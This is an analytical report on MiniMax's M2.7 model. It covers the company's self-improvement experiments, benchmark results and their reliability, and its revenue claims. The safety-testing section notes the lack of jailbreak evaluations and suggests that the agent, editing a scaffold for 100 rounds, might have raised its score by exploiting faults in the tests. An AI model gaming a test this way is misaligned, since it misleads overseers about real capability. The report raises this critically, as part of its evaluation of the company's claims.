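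The first comes from the team that runs reinforcement learning. A researcher talks with an agent about an idea for an experiment, and the agent looks up related papers, prepares the data and starts the run. The agent then watches the results, reads the logs when something goes wrong, and fixes code or changes settings. According to MiniMax, M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of this workflow.

This example is the most closely connected to M2.7's own weights, because the experiments were part of developing the model. An earlier internal version must have done the work, since the finished M2.7 didn't exist yet. That version also wrote all the code for the agent's workspace, including its memory and tools. People still set the goals, planned the experiments and made the major decisions after reviewing the results.

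The 30% to 50% figure is MiniMax's own, and the company doesn't explain what it counted. It could be hours of work, steps in a process or requests to colleagues. If it means hours, taking that share of the work off researchers would let them do 1.4 to 2 times as much, if supervising the agent took no time. The experiments would run no faster. To show what M2.7 contributed, MiniMax would need to compare the team's progress with and without the agent, or with a different model in the same role.

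### A hundred rounds of changes to a scaffold

In the second example, MiniMax gave M2.7 a scaffold for programming tasks and told it to improve a model's results. M2.7 looked at failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, ran the tests again, and then kept or reversed the change. It did this for more than 100 rounds without human help, and the score on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%.

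None of the changes altered the model's weights. M2.7 searched for better sampling settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each token) and penalties for repetition. It also wrote more specific working instructions and added code that detects when an agent is stuck in a loop. People chose the goal and supplied the starting scaffold.

MiniMax doesn't publish the tests or the scores before and after, so "30%" could mean a rise from 50 to 65 or from 50 to 80. Testing so many versions and keeping what scores best can also inflate the result, because some versions will score well by luck. If the model had an even chance of solving each of 200 tasks, a typical score would be 50%, but the best of 100 runs would be around 59% even if no change had made any difference, which would look like an 18% improvement.

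MiniMax reports no final test on new tasks, which would show how much of the 30% gain was real. It also doesn't compare M2.7 with a simple program that tries sampling settings at random, though such a program might find some of the same gains.

Customers may not have benefited much anyway. A developer who uses M2.7 in another company's coding tool gets that tool's scaffold, without MiniMax's loop detection or instructions. Sampling settings are easier to pass on, and MiniMax recommends several to people who run the downloaded model, including a temperature of 1.0. It doesn't say whether it found these settings during the 100 rounds.

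### Twenty-two machine-learning competitions

The third example uses MLE Bench Lite, a public test from OpenAI made up of 22 past competitions in which people trained models to make predictions from data. An entry wins a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human competitors. M2.7 had 24 hours and one modest graphics chip for each competition. After every round, it wrote notes on what it had done, criticized its own result, and used the notes and the criticism to plan the next round.

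MiniMax ran the whole set three times. The best run won nine gold medals, five silver and one bronze, and the average medal rate was 66.6%. The table compares this rate with those of the other models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. The last column is calculated from the rates.

| Model | Developer | Average medal rate | Medals in three runs, out of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 75.7% | 50 |
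| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 72.7% | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 71.2% | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 66.6% | 44 |
| M2.7 | MiniMax | 66.6% | 44 |
| M2.5 | MiniMax | 51.5% | 34 |

The launch post describes M2.7's result as second only to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it leaves out Sonnet 4.6, which also did better. Still, M2.7 won ten more medals than M2.5, or about three more per run. Its three runs were also very consistent. The best won 15 medals, so the other two must have won 15 and 14.

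M2.7 trained small models for each competition, but its own weights stayed the same. People chose the competitions, the time limit and the hardware, and had some part in making the scaffold. According to the launch post, MiniMax's staff designed and implemented the scaffold, while according to the technical report, it contains no human-written code. Both could be true if people designed the scaffold and a model wrote the code.

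MiniMax ran the test itself, but it chose each competition's best entry using one set of data and awarded the medal using another, so lucky entries had less of an advantage than in the scaffold experiment. M2.7 could also search the web, which is a bigger worry because the competitions are old and people have published solutions to many of them. MiniMax doesn't mention blocking those pages.

Even if the score is fair, it measures M2.7's skill at machine-learning engineering, which is different from improving itself. MiniMax points out that the medal rate rose steadily during the 24 hours, but any search that keeps its best entry so far will tend to show such a rise. A fair comparison would give M2.7 the same 24 hours without its notes and self-criticism, perhaps starting afresh each time. Another likely cause of the gain over M2.5 is that MiniMax had added machine-learning engineering to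 the training tasks for its newer models.

M2.7 seems to have been useful to MiniMax's researchers, much as coding agents were to other developers by then. But MiniMax has published nothing that separates the effect of self-evolution on M2.7's quality from that of better training tasks and more reinforcement learning. Customers would have had little reason to buy the model because of self-evolution.

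### Safety testing

Neither MiniMax's launch post nor the main text of *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports a safety evaluation of M2.7. Such an evaluation would usually cover whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether users can get around those refusals with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. For an agent, it should also cover what the model does with access to files and the internet. The technical report gives results for M2.7 on 23 tests, all of which measure ability. MiniMax may have tested the model's safety privately.

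The closest outside evidence comes from Holistic AI, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI and tested the original M2. M2 and Claude both resisted 100% of the company's jailbreak attempts, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted 42%. But the result covers only one kind of risk, and the later training that made M2.7 a better agent could have changed how it responds.

The omission matters more because MiniMax says it is extending its command-line training tasks towards autonomous cybersecurity research, including vulnerability analysis. Attackers as well as defenders can use the ability to find weaknesses in software, and MiniMax reports no measure of how M2.7 responds to requests for help with an attack.

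In the self-evolution experiments, the agent edited code for 100 rounds to raise a score. It might have found a way to do so without doing the work better, for example by exploiting a fault in the tests. MiniMax mentions "safety guardrails" in the research agent's workspace but doesn't describe them, and it doesn't report looking for this kind of cheating. A company that wanted to give M2.7 access to its own systems in spring 2026 would have had to do the safety testing itself.

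## How to read M2.7's test results

MiniMax wrote in its launch post that M2.7 was close to Claude Opus 4.6's best level. This was true on SWE-bench Pro, a bug-fixing test on which all the leading models scored about the same, but M2.7 trailed Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on most other tests. Outside testers found it no better at fixing bugs than M2.5, which came out a month earlier, though it was much better than M2.5 at office work and much less likely to make up answers. Overall, it matched GLM-5, one of the best Chinese models of the time, and cost less. That was enough to win paying customers in spring 2026, though programmers already using M2.5 had little reason to switch.

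### What the tests involve

In SWE-bench Pro, the model gets the code of a real software project and a description of a problem, and has to edit the code so that the project's tests pass. SWE-bench Multilingual and Multi-SWE-bench are variations on this. In NL2Repo, the model has to produce a whole project from a written description. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks in areas such as system administration, data processing and security, and the model gets credit for a task only if its work passes every check.

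For office work, GDPval-AA uses 220 professional tasks whose output is a document, a spreadsheet or slides. An AI judge compares two models' work on the same task and picks the better one. MEWC v2 contains 100 hard problems from the Microsoft Excel World Championship. Finance Modeling Pro covers financial models built in Excel, which MiniMax grades against expert-written criteria. MM Claw is based on common tasks in OpenClaw, a popular personal-assistant agent.

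Some tests involve no tools. MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam has much harder questions. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

The scores below are a selection from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. An asterisk marks a test that MiniMax describes as its own, and a dash means MiniMax gives no score.

| Test | M2.7 | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
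|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 56.2 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 70.5 | – |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 52.7 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 49.0 | – |
| NL2Repo* | 39.8 | 26.6 | 43.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 57.0 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| GDPval-AA | 50.0 | 35.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 41.0 |
| MM Claw* | 62.7 | 57.6 | 75.4 | 73.6 | 61.8 |
| MEWC v2* | 63.3 | 49.8 | 62.0 | 76.5 | 42.2 |
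| Finance Modeling Pro* | 57.0 | 33.8 | 69.0 | 75.3 | 35.6 |
| IFBench | 76.0 | 72.0 | 53.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 19.0 | 36.7 | 41.6 | 44.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.8 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 91.2 |

M2.7 is 1.1 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, but that result is not very informative. All five models in the table score within 3.5 points of each other, and M2.5 was already less than two points behind Opus 4.6. Scores are much further apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where M2.7 trails Opus 4.6 by 8 points and GPT-5.4 by 18. Across all 23 tests in MiniMax's report, M2.7 beats Opus 4.6 on six, ties on one and loses on sixteen.

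M2.7's improvement over M2.5 is also uneven, with larger gains in office work than in coding. In coding, it gains 0.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, 2.4 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 1.4 on Multi-SWE-bench. In office work, it gains 15 points on GDPval-AA, 13.5 on MEWC v2 and 23.2 on Finance Modeling Pro. It is still 12 points behind Opus 4.6 on financial modelling, but a customer who had found M2.5 useless for spreadsheets might well have tried again with M2.7.

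M2.7 scores lower than M2.5 on only one of the 23 tests, MMLU-Pro. The 3.4-point drop is probably too large to be chance, because the test has thousands of questions. M2.7 may have lost some general knowledge as MiniMax trained it harder on agent tasks, or MiniMax may have run the test differently for the two models. A loss of general knowledge would matter little to someone buying a coding agent.

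### Who wrote the test

MiniMax wrote or selected seven of the 23 tests. M2.7's average gain over M2.5 is 11.2 points on those seven and 5.4 on the other 16. The difference could be innocent, since a company naturally writes tests for the skills it is trying to improve. But outsiders can't easily rerun MiniMax's tests or see how closely the tasks resemble its training tasks, so the gains on those seven deserve less weight.

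M2.7 looks weaker in an outside test of OpenClaw tasks than on MM Claw. *WildClawBench* (2026) lists M2.7's results task by task, with one run each. On ten office and research tasks, such as scheduling meetings and summarizing papers, M2.7 averaged 36%, with 95.5% on one task and zero on another. Five of the ten runs lasted exactly 600, 900 or 1,200 seconds, which suggests they ran out of time. The two tests contain different tasks, so MiniMax's figure of 62.7% on MM Claw could still be accurate, but someone setting up M2.7 as an assistant should have expected many half-finished jobs.

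GDPval-AA is a public test with an outside judge, but M2.7's training included GDPval tasks. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has a page on MiniMax M2.7 with results from other professional tests around the time of release. M2.7 ranked 19th of 40 models on financial research by agents, 24th of 92 on corporate finance questions and 70th of 100 on tax. Those are respectable results for a cheap model, but they don't put it among the leaders in finance.

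### The scaffold and the settings

A coding score depends on both the model and the scaffold it runs in. MiniMax advertised 80.2% for M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, an older bug-fixing test, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives the same model 74.2% in a very simple scaffold whose only tool is a command line. That six-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between models in the coding rows above.

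For SWE-bench Pro, the two similar tests and NL2Repo, MiniMax ran every model except GPT-5.4 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and it replaced Claude Code's standard instructions. It ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex. M2.7's lead over GPT-5.4 on Multi-SWE-bench could therefore come partly from the difference in setup.

MiniMax says it ran each competitor at its strongest reasoning setting, which it lists as "high" for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 also had a higher setting, "xhigh", which Vals AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis used. GPT-5.4 might have done better at that setting than MiniMax's table shows.

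MiniMax took some competitors' Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores from their developers' reports and doesn't mark which ones. If GPT-5.4's 75.1 came from OpenAI, it may reflect a different scaffold or time limit. The exact gap between M2.7 and GPT-5.4 is therefore uncertain, but M2.7 was probably well behind the leaders, because Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat it by at least 8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 2 points ahead of M2.7.

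### How many points make a difference

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. MiniMax removed much of this variation from its scores by averaging four trials on the main coding tests and three on its own office tests, but it used only one attempt per question on the knowledge and reasoning tests.

Repeated trials don't help with the other source of luck, which is the choice of tasks. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error, a common measure of this uncertainty, is about

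$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of M2.7's 57% score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 is 5.2 points. On a test with 500 tasks it would be about 2 points. Two models tested on the same tasks share some of the luck in which tasks were chosen, so a comparison between them is more precise than either score. Even so, a gain of 0.8 points on a 500-task test means only four more tasks solved, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's 18-point lead over M2.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is far too big to be chance.

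### Why GDPval-AA is 1495 in one document and 50.0 in another

MiniMax's launch post gives M2.7's GDPval-AA result as 1495, and the company's technical report gives the same result as 50.0. The 1495 figure is an Elo rating, a measure from chess based on a player's wins and losses against others. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA and calculates the ratings from the judge's choices between pairs of submissions.

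The ratings have to be on a scale from 0 to 100 before they can go into an average with other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a formula for doing this with a related test, and systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* gives the same one for the later version of GDPval-AA:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000}$$

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 100 count as 100. The formula also reproduces MiniMax's table. The Elo ratings here come from Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7: Everything you need to know*, published a week after the release.

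| Model | Elo | Formula gives | MiniMax's table | How often M2.7 should win against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.7 | 1495 | 49.8 | 50.0 | – |
| M2.5 | 1203 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 84% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1606 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1667 | 58.4 | 58.0 | 27% |

MiniMax seems to have rounded the converted scores to whole numbers. A score of 50.0 doesn't mean that M2.7 completed half the tasks, and a rating of 1495 can't be interpreted without the other models' ratings.

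The last column uses the standard Elo formula, in which a lead of *D* points corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). M2.7 should beat M2.5 in about five comparisons out of six and Opus 4.6 in about one out of three. The gain over M2.5 is big for one month, even allowing for the overlap with M2.7's training tasks. In June, Artificial Analysis changed the judges and reset the scale to put human experts at 1000, so M2.7's 1495 can't be compared with ratings from the new version.

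### Independent coding tests

Independent results don't support MiniMax's claim that M2.7 was close to the best models at coding. SWE-rebench (2026) is a leaderboard that regularly switches to newer GitHub problems, which are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. In April, it tested M2.7 on 57 problems from February. The table shows these results alongside Vals AI's.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI | SWE-rebench |
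|---|---|---|
| M2.7 | 73.8% | 51.9% |
| M2.5 | 74.2% | 54.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 62.3% |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 58.5% |

M2.7 scored slightly below M2.5 on both tests, by two tasks out of 500 on Vals AI's test and about one and a half out of 57 on SWE-rebench. These differences are too small to show that it got worse. Together with the tiny gain on SWE-bench Pro, they suggest that M2.7 fixed bugs about as well as M2.5.

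M2.7 trails Opus 4.6 by 4.4 points on Vals AI's test and by 13.4 on SWE-rebench. It beats GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 on the older test but loses to both on the newer one. Perhaps MiniMax's training suits the style of SWE-bench, or some answers to the older problems may have leaked into the training data. Luck could also explain part of the difference, since the 11-point gap to GLM-5 on SWE-rebench amounts to only six problems.

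M2.7's SWE-rebench result may be contaminated under the benchmark's rule, because GitHub users posted the problems before the model's release. Contamination normally raises a model's score, so it doesn't explain a low one.

M2.7 also took longer. Vals AI measured an average of 14 minutes 46 seconds per task, compared with 6 minutes 43 seconds for M2.5. M2.7 solved 31% of the 42 tasks that would take a person one to four hours, and M2.5 solved 38%, so the extra time doesn't seem to have helped with hard problems. Kilo, which sells a coding tool that works with more than 500 models, also found M2.7 notably slower than its predecessors and suggested M2.5 for quick work.

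On SWE-rebench, M2.7 used 28% more tokens per problem than M2.5, and each problem cost $0.24 instead of $0.13. The cost rose faster than token use, which fits the higher price of cached input. A customer who switched to M2.7 for bug fixing could have paid MiniMax nearly twice as much for about the same results.

Automatic tests also miss differences in the quality of code. In Kilo's *We Tested MiniMax M2.7 Against Claude Opus 4.6*, both models found all ten security flaws in a program and fixed them, but Opus 4.6's fixes were better. It protected stored passwords with scrypt, a deliberately slow method that makes passwords harder to guess, and added different random data to each one. M2.7 used SHA-256, which is fast and therefore easier to attack, and added the same secret to every password, though its output included a note that a stronger method would be better. A company could have used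 M2.7 to find the flaws and had a person or a stronger model write the fixes.

### Broader measurements

Artificial Analysis combines ten tests of agent work, coding, science and general ability into its Intelligence Index. M2.7 scored 50 in March 2026, eight points more than M2.5, the same as GLM-5 and three points more than Kimi K2.5.

Artificial Analysis' results agree closely with MiniMax's on several tests. Both report that M2.7 gained 9 points over M2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, 4 on IFBench and 4 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On a harder selection of Terminal-Bench tasks, Artificial Analysis found that M2.7 gained 5 points, close to the 5.3 that MiniMax reports on version 2.0. On reasoning over long texts, though, it found a gain of only 3 points, while MiniMax reports 7. MiniMax's scores generally seem honest, and the misleading impression comes mostly from which ones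 it emphasized.

MiniMax also left a bad result out of its table. Artificial Analysis found that M2.7 scored 11 points lower than M2.5 on the telecom part of τ²-bench, the customer-service test MiniMax had used to choose M2's design. A business wanting a customer-service agent would have had good reason to stay with M2.5.

Another of Artificial Analysis' tests, AA-Omniscience, measures a model's factual knowledge and how often it makes up answers. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so a model can lower it by declining to answer. M2.7's rate was 34%, compared with 89% for M2.5 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

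M2.7 was only slightly more accurate than M2.5, but it gave far fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured M2.5's accuracy at 25% in February. The published figures imply that out of 100 questions, M2.5 got about 25 right and 66 wrong and declined to answer the rest, while M2.7 got about 26 right and 25 wrong and declined about half. The drop in wrong answers may have been M2.7's most valuable improvement for research or financial work, where a confident mistake can do more harm than a missing answer.

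M2.7 generated 87 million tokens during the index tests, 55% more than M2.5. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), about 79 million of them were reasoning, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Customers pay for reasoning tokens as output. M2.7 still used about a fifth fewer tokens than GLM-5 for the same overall score, and each token cost less. M2.7 was one of the best choices in March for a developer who wanted a capable, low-cost general agent.

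### How long the position lasted

Competitors overtook M2.7 in the ten weeks before Yun's interview. A copy of the index from 31 May, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), shows Kimi K2.6 at 54 and the leader, Claude Opus 4.8, at 61. M2.7 had scored 50 on the same scale. In early June, MiniMax's M3 scored five points higher than M2.7 while using about as many tokens.

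By September 2026 the best models solved 96% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified, and Vals AI stopped running the test because it no longer distinguished between new models. M2.7 scored 73.8%, which ranked it 51st of 88 entries. By November, Artificial Analysis listed M2.7 as deprecated on its page for the model and recommended M3 instead.

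## How to check whether annualized revenue doubled

M2.7 was cheap and capable enough to attract customers in spring 2026, so fast growth in ARR is believable. Readers can check the growth against the accounts MiniMax published in August, which fit a rough doubling between February and late May, to a little over $300 million. The accounts are harder to reconcile with Yun's claim that ARR doubled within two months, but they don't rule it out.

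### How ARR is calculated

A company can calculate ARR by multiplying a month's revenue by 12 or a week's by 52. The two methods agree when sales are steady, but when sales are growing, the last week of a month gives a higher figure than the whole month. If sales grow 26% a month, the last week's figure is about 9% higher, and if they grow 41% a month, it is about 14% higher.

MiniMax doesn't seem to have published its method for annualizing revenue. TMTPost's *MiniMax 的中报魔术* (2026), a critical article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that another outlet, Huxiu, suspected MiniMax of multiplying one week's revenue by 52. The article says most of the industry multiplies a month's revenue by 12. MiniMax's statements neither confirm this suspicion nor rule it out. In the transcript of the March results call, Futu's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast*, Yan gives the February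 figure without explaining it. Earlier in the call, MiniMax's head of investor relations referred listeners to the results announcement for definitions of its unofficial financial measures, but the matching passage in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) defines only adjusted net loss.

ARR is also unaudited. It doesn't appear in the annual report's business review or financial discussion, or anywhere in the half-year results. Ernst & Young audited the 2025 accounts and reviewed the half-year ones, a lighter check than an audit, but neither check covered ARR.

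The uncertainty about the method affects the level of ARR more than its growth. If MiniMax used the same method in February and May, the doubling reflects revenue growth whichever method it was. If it switched from annualizing a month's revenue to annualizing a week's, the switch would have added about 9% to 14%, far too little to produce a doubling by itself.

### How much of the revenue recurs

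The term ARR comes from software companies that sell yearly contracts. If a customer has signed up for 12 months at $1,000 a month, the company can reasonably expect $12,000 of annual revenue. A developer who pays for tokens usually hasn't committed to buying more.

MiniMax splits its revenue by when it delivers the service. In the first half of 2026, it booked $82.5 million, or 71%, "at a point in time", as companies normally do for API requests fulfilled at once. That share was 60% a year earlier. It booked the other $34.1 million over a period, as companies usually do for subscriptions. The accounts don't show which products are in each category, but the shift suggests that MiniMax had become less like a subscription business just as ARR became its headline figure.

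Customers had also paid little in advance. At the end of June, MiniMax held $18.3 million in customer payments for services it had not yet provided, up from $7.5 million in December. The June balance equals about three weeks of revenue at $300 million a year. Most of the rest of a year's ARR depended on customers continuing to use the models or renewing their plans.

Past usage is a weaker guide to future revenue here than it would be for a business with yearly contracts. Sacra's *MiniMax*, a profile by a firm that estimates companies' revenue, says customers can easily switch between MiniMax and other Chinese models such as Kimi and DeepSeek. Usage can still be dependable, since a company that has built M2.7 into its software won't replace it every week. That company's use may also grow without a new contract.

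### Two months or three

The company statement that Jiemian reported refers to a two-month period that began in late March. The $150 million figure is for February, which ended three months before late May.

The difference matters because revenue has to compound at 26% a month to double in three months and at 41% a month to double in two. The table shows how much a later starting point could raise the final figure, assuming ARR was exactly $150 million at the end of February.

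| Growth during March | ARR in late March | Twice that, in late May |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | $300 million |
| 10% | $165 million | $330 million |
| 22% | $183 million | $366 million |
| 41% | $212 million | $424 million |

MiniMax's revenue grew by roughly 10% a month over the winter. Revenue in the second half of 2025 was $48.6 million, an annual rate of $97 million, and the annual rate reached $150 million about four and a half months after the middle of that period. The 22% is the average monthly growth between the first and second quarters of 2026, which can be calculated from the accounts.

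If Yun meant exactly two months, the press figure of $300 million was probably too low by tens of millions of dollars. If she was comparing May with the February figure, $300 million was about right. The timing also affects how much of the growth M2.7 could have caused, since it can't have caused growth before its release.

### What the quarterly revenue shows

MiniMax doesn't publish quarterly accounts, but Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026) reports from the August results call that second-quarter revenue was 81.8% above the first quarter's. The two add up to $116.6 million, so if first-quarter revenue was *q*, then

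$$q+1.818q=116.6$$

so *q* is $41.4 million, and the second quarter was $75.2 million. Multiplied by four, these come to annual rates of about $165 million and $301 million. Ernst & Young's review covered the half-year total, while the split between quarters depends on the company's figure of 81.8%.

This is good evidence for the level of ARR. The second-quarter average is centred on mid-May, and revenue was growing, so ARR was very likely at least $300 million by late May. The first-quarter average also fits Yan's disclosure for February, the middle month of that quarter: $165 million is only a little above his "more than $150 million".

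Quarterly totals are less helpful on timing, because very different monthly revenues can add up to the same totals. The table shows three possible paths that match both quarterly totals. Figures are monthly revenue multiplied by 12, in millions of dollars.

| Path | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 22% a month | 134 | 163 | 199 | 243 | 297 | 362 |
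| Doubling from February to May | 140 | 152 | 204 | 250 | 304 | 348 |
| Doubling from March to May | 165 | 165 | 166 | 235 | 332 | 335 |

If growth is steady, revenue doubles in about three and a half months. Annualized daily revenue would have reached about $320 million by 28 May, almost twice its mid-February level. So revenue could have nearly doubled since February without a sudden jump, and the May total could be fully double the February total if growth was just slightly uneven.

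A doubling between March and May needs a stranger path. Let *m* be March revenue at an annual rate. If revenue then grew evenly, April was 1.41*m* and May was 2*m*. If June was no lower than May, the three months together came to at least 5.41*m*. The second quarter averaged $301 million, so

$$5.41\,m\le 3\times 301$$

and *m* was at most $167 million. But the average for the whole first quarter was $165 million. Revenue must therefore have been almost flat from January to March, doubled by May and then been flat again in June.

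If nearly all the growth came in May, March could have been as high as $180 million, but January and February would then have averaged at least $158 million, so revenue would still have grown little during the first quarter. That is hard to reconcile with Yan's statement on the March call that growth had accelerated sharply after the end of 2025. They could both be true if most of the acceleration came around New Year, but revenue would have had to jump well above its late-2025 level then.

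Yun's claim is easier to reconcile with the published figures if MiniMax annualizes single weeks. Annualized revenue could then have been about $180 million in late March, doubled to $360 million by late May and stayed there through June. Growth in February and March would still have been slow, but the path would no longer seem contrived. This method would also make MiniMax's figures less comparable with other companies'.

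The simplest explanation is still that ARR about doubled from the February figure and that "two months" was approximate. Revenue rose 82% between the quarters, which is close to doubling over about three months.

Recognized revenue is much stronger evidence than ARR, but it can include money that customers haven't paid yet. At the end of June, customers owed MiniMax $39.1 million, or about 47 days of second-quarter revenue, up from $10.7 million in December. Business customers often pay some weeks after receiving an invoice, so the amount isn't alarming, but it means MiniMax hadn't yet collected part of the revenue from the spring's growth.

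### The $400 million estimate for April

Sacra writes that MiniMax's annualized revenue had reached $400 million by April 2026, but gives no source for the figure. It treats the May announcement as support because, it says, MiniMax confirmed that this revenue had more than doubled since February. Doubling the February figure gives only $300 million, so the announcement is weak support for $400 million.

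The accounts are strong evidence against the estimate. At $400 million a year, April would have brought in $33.3 million. That leaves $41.9 million of the second quarter's revenue for May and June together, an annual rate of about $250 million. Revenue would have fallen by more than a third around the time Yun told Bloomberg that it had more than doubled. If revenue didn't fall during the quarter, April's annual rate was at most the quarter's average of $301 million.

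Sacra may have used a forecast, a single very good week or a figure from a private source that measured something else. Whatever its origin, Sacra's figure isn't a reliable basis for dating the doubling. Its $100 million estimate for the end of 2025 is more believable, because the accounts show an average rate of $97 million for the second half of that year.

### How an ARR figure can mislead

Most of the ways ARR can mislead make a company look bigger or faster-growing than it is, but a few make it look smaller or slower-growing. The figures below estimate the size of these effects for MiniMax in spring 2026, where its accounts or the calendar make that possible.

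| What happens | Effect | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The company annualizes the last week of a growing month | ARR is too high compared with the whole month | 9% to 14% |
| It multiplies February's usage revenue by 12, though the month has only 28 days | February is too low, so later growth looks too fast | Growth from February to May is overstated by up to 11% |
| It counts customers' payments before it has provided the service | ARR is too high while prepayments are rising | At most 14% of second-quarter revenue |
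| It includes one-off projects or large purchases of credits | ARR is too high | Unknown |
| It picks an unusually good week or month | ARR is too high | Unknown |
| Customers leave or prices fall afterwards | ARR is too high as a forecast | Unknown |
| Sales keep growing afterwards | ARR is too low as a forecast | Second-quarter revenue was twice what February's ARR implied |
| The company says "more than" instead of giving a number | The level is too low, and growth calculated from it may be wrong either way | With steady growth, February was $163 million, not $150 million |

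Prepayments could explain part of the difficulty over timing. The money MiniMax held for services it had yet to provide rose by $10.7 million in the half-year. If all of that increase came in the second quarter and MiniMax counts prepayments in its ARR, the quarter's annualized rate was about $344 million instead of $301 million. That would make a doubling after March more plausible.

The length of February matters only if MiniMax annualizes revenue by multiplying a whole month's total by 12. A customer who used the same number of tokens every day would have paid 11% more in May than in February, because May has three more days. A reported doubling from February to May would therefore mean that daily usage revenue had risen by only 81%. Comparing March with May avoids this problem because both have 31 days.

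Even combined, the effects with a known size could not make flat sales look like a doubling. One-off purchases are harder to rule out for a single month, but the accounts cover the whole quarter, and a brief surge would have to be enormous to raise three months of revenue by 82%. The main risk in using MiniMax's ARR is treating it as next year's revenue.

### From $300 million to $800 million

On the August results call, Yan gave an ARR of more than $800 million, about 3.4 times MiniMax's annualized first-half revenue of $233 million. TMTPost objects that the ARR is nearly seven times the revenue MiniMax booked in the first half, but that comparison is unfair because it sets a yearly rate against six months of sales.

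That is still a very large jump. An ARR of $800 million would mean revenue of about $67 million in August, nearly as much as in the whole second quarter, which averaged $25 million a month. Going from $300 million in late May to $800 million in late August requires growth of 39% a month, almost as fast as the doubling in two months that the spring accounts make doubtful.

The growth may well be real. M3 was on sale by then, and Caijing reports that the company credited better models for the rise in ARR. But the company's video model, H3, had been out for only about three weeks when Yan spoke, and use of the official H3 service was growing quickly. If many people were trying H3 for the first time, the August figure may include a temporary surge.

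Caijing also reports that token use in July was 20 times January's. This shows strong demand, but it doesn't confirm the revenue figure, because token use can grow much faster than revenue. Assuming steady growth, annualized revenue was $134 million in January, so even $800 million is only about six times as much. In the winter, ARR seems to have risen by only about half while M2 token use rose sixfold.

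Management was confident of reaching $1 billion by the end of the year, according to TMTPost, which also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of the same amount. Growing from $800 million in August to $1 billion in December would take only about 6% a month. Management may have chosen a target it was sure to meet, or it may have known that August was unusually strong. MiniMax doesn't appear to have published a newer ARR figure by early December. Sacra still uses the August ARR figure, even though it gives a market value from 16 October.

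### What analysts expected

Jain (2026), writing for S&P Global on 22 April, reports that analysts on average expected MiniMax to earn $219 million in revenue in 2026, mostly from consumer products. By then M2.7 had been out for five weeks, and the February ARR had been public for seven.

MiniMax's revenue was $41.4 million in the first quarter, so the forecast implied an average of about $59 million for each of the other three. Second-quarter revenue was 27% higher than that. If quarterly revenue had then stayed flat, the year's total would have been $267 million, 22% above the forecast. Yun had said that the growth in ARR probably exceeded the company's expectations, and it clearly exceeded the analysts'. But an average forecast can be slow to change because it may include estimates that analysts haven't updated for weeks.

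The August figure implies that the April forecast was much further off. If July revenue only matched the second quarter's monthly average and revenue stayed at $67 million a month from August to December, the total for 2026, including the first half, would be about $475 million, more than twice the April forecast. The actual total should be available in about March 2027. If it is below $400 million, either August was a peak or that month's ARR included money that MiniMax couldn't yet book as revenue.

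## Who the million enterprise users are, and who pays

MiniMax's million enterprise users are all the accounts that have ever sent a request to its API, including individuals, people who tried a model once and accounts that never paid anything. In the first nine months of 2025, fewer than one account in fifty used at least $50 worth of API calls. The company's financial statements confirm that revenue grew quickly, but they don't show that a million businesses pay for its models. Enterprise services still supplied most of the new revenue in 2026, so a fairly small group of heavy users probably paid for much of the growth.

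### What MiniMax counts

In its draft listing document, MiniMax defines a customer of its open platform as a registered account that has made API calls. A single call seems to be enough, and the definition doesn't require payment. Users register with basic contact details, such as an email address, a phone number and a nickname. MiniMax doesn't ask for a business licence and admits that it can't reliably tell companies from individual developers, so it probably doesn't know how many of the million are companies.

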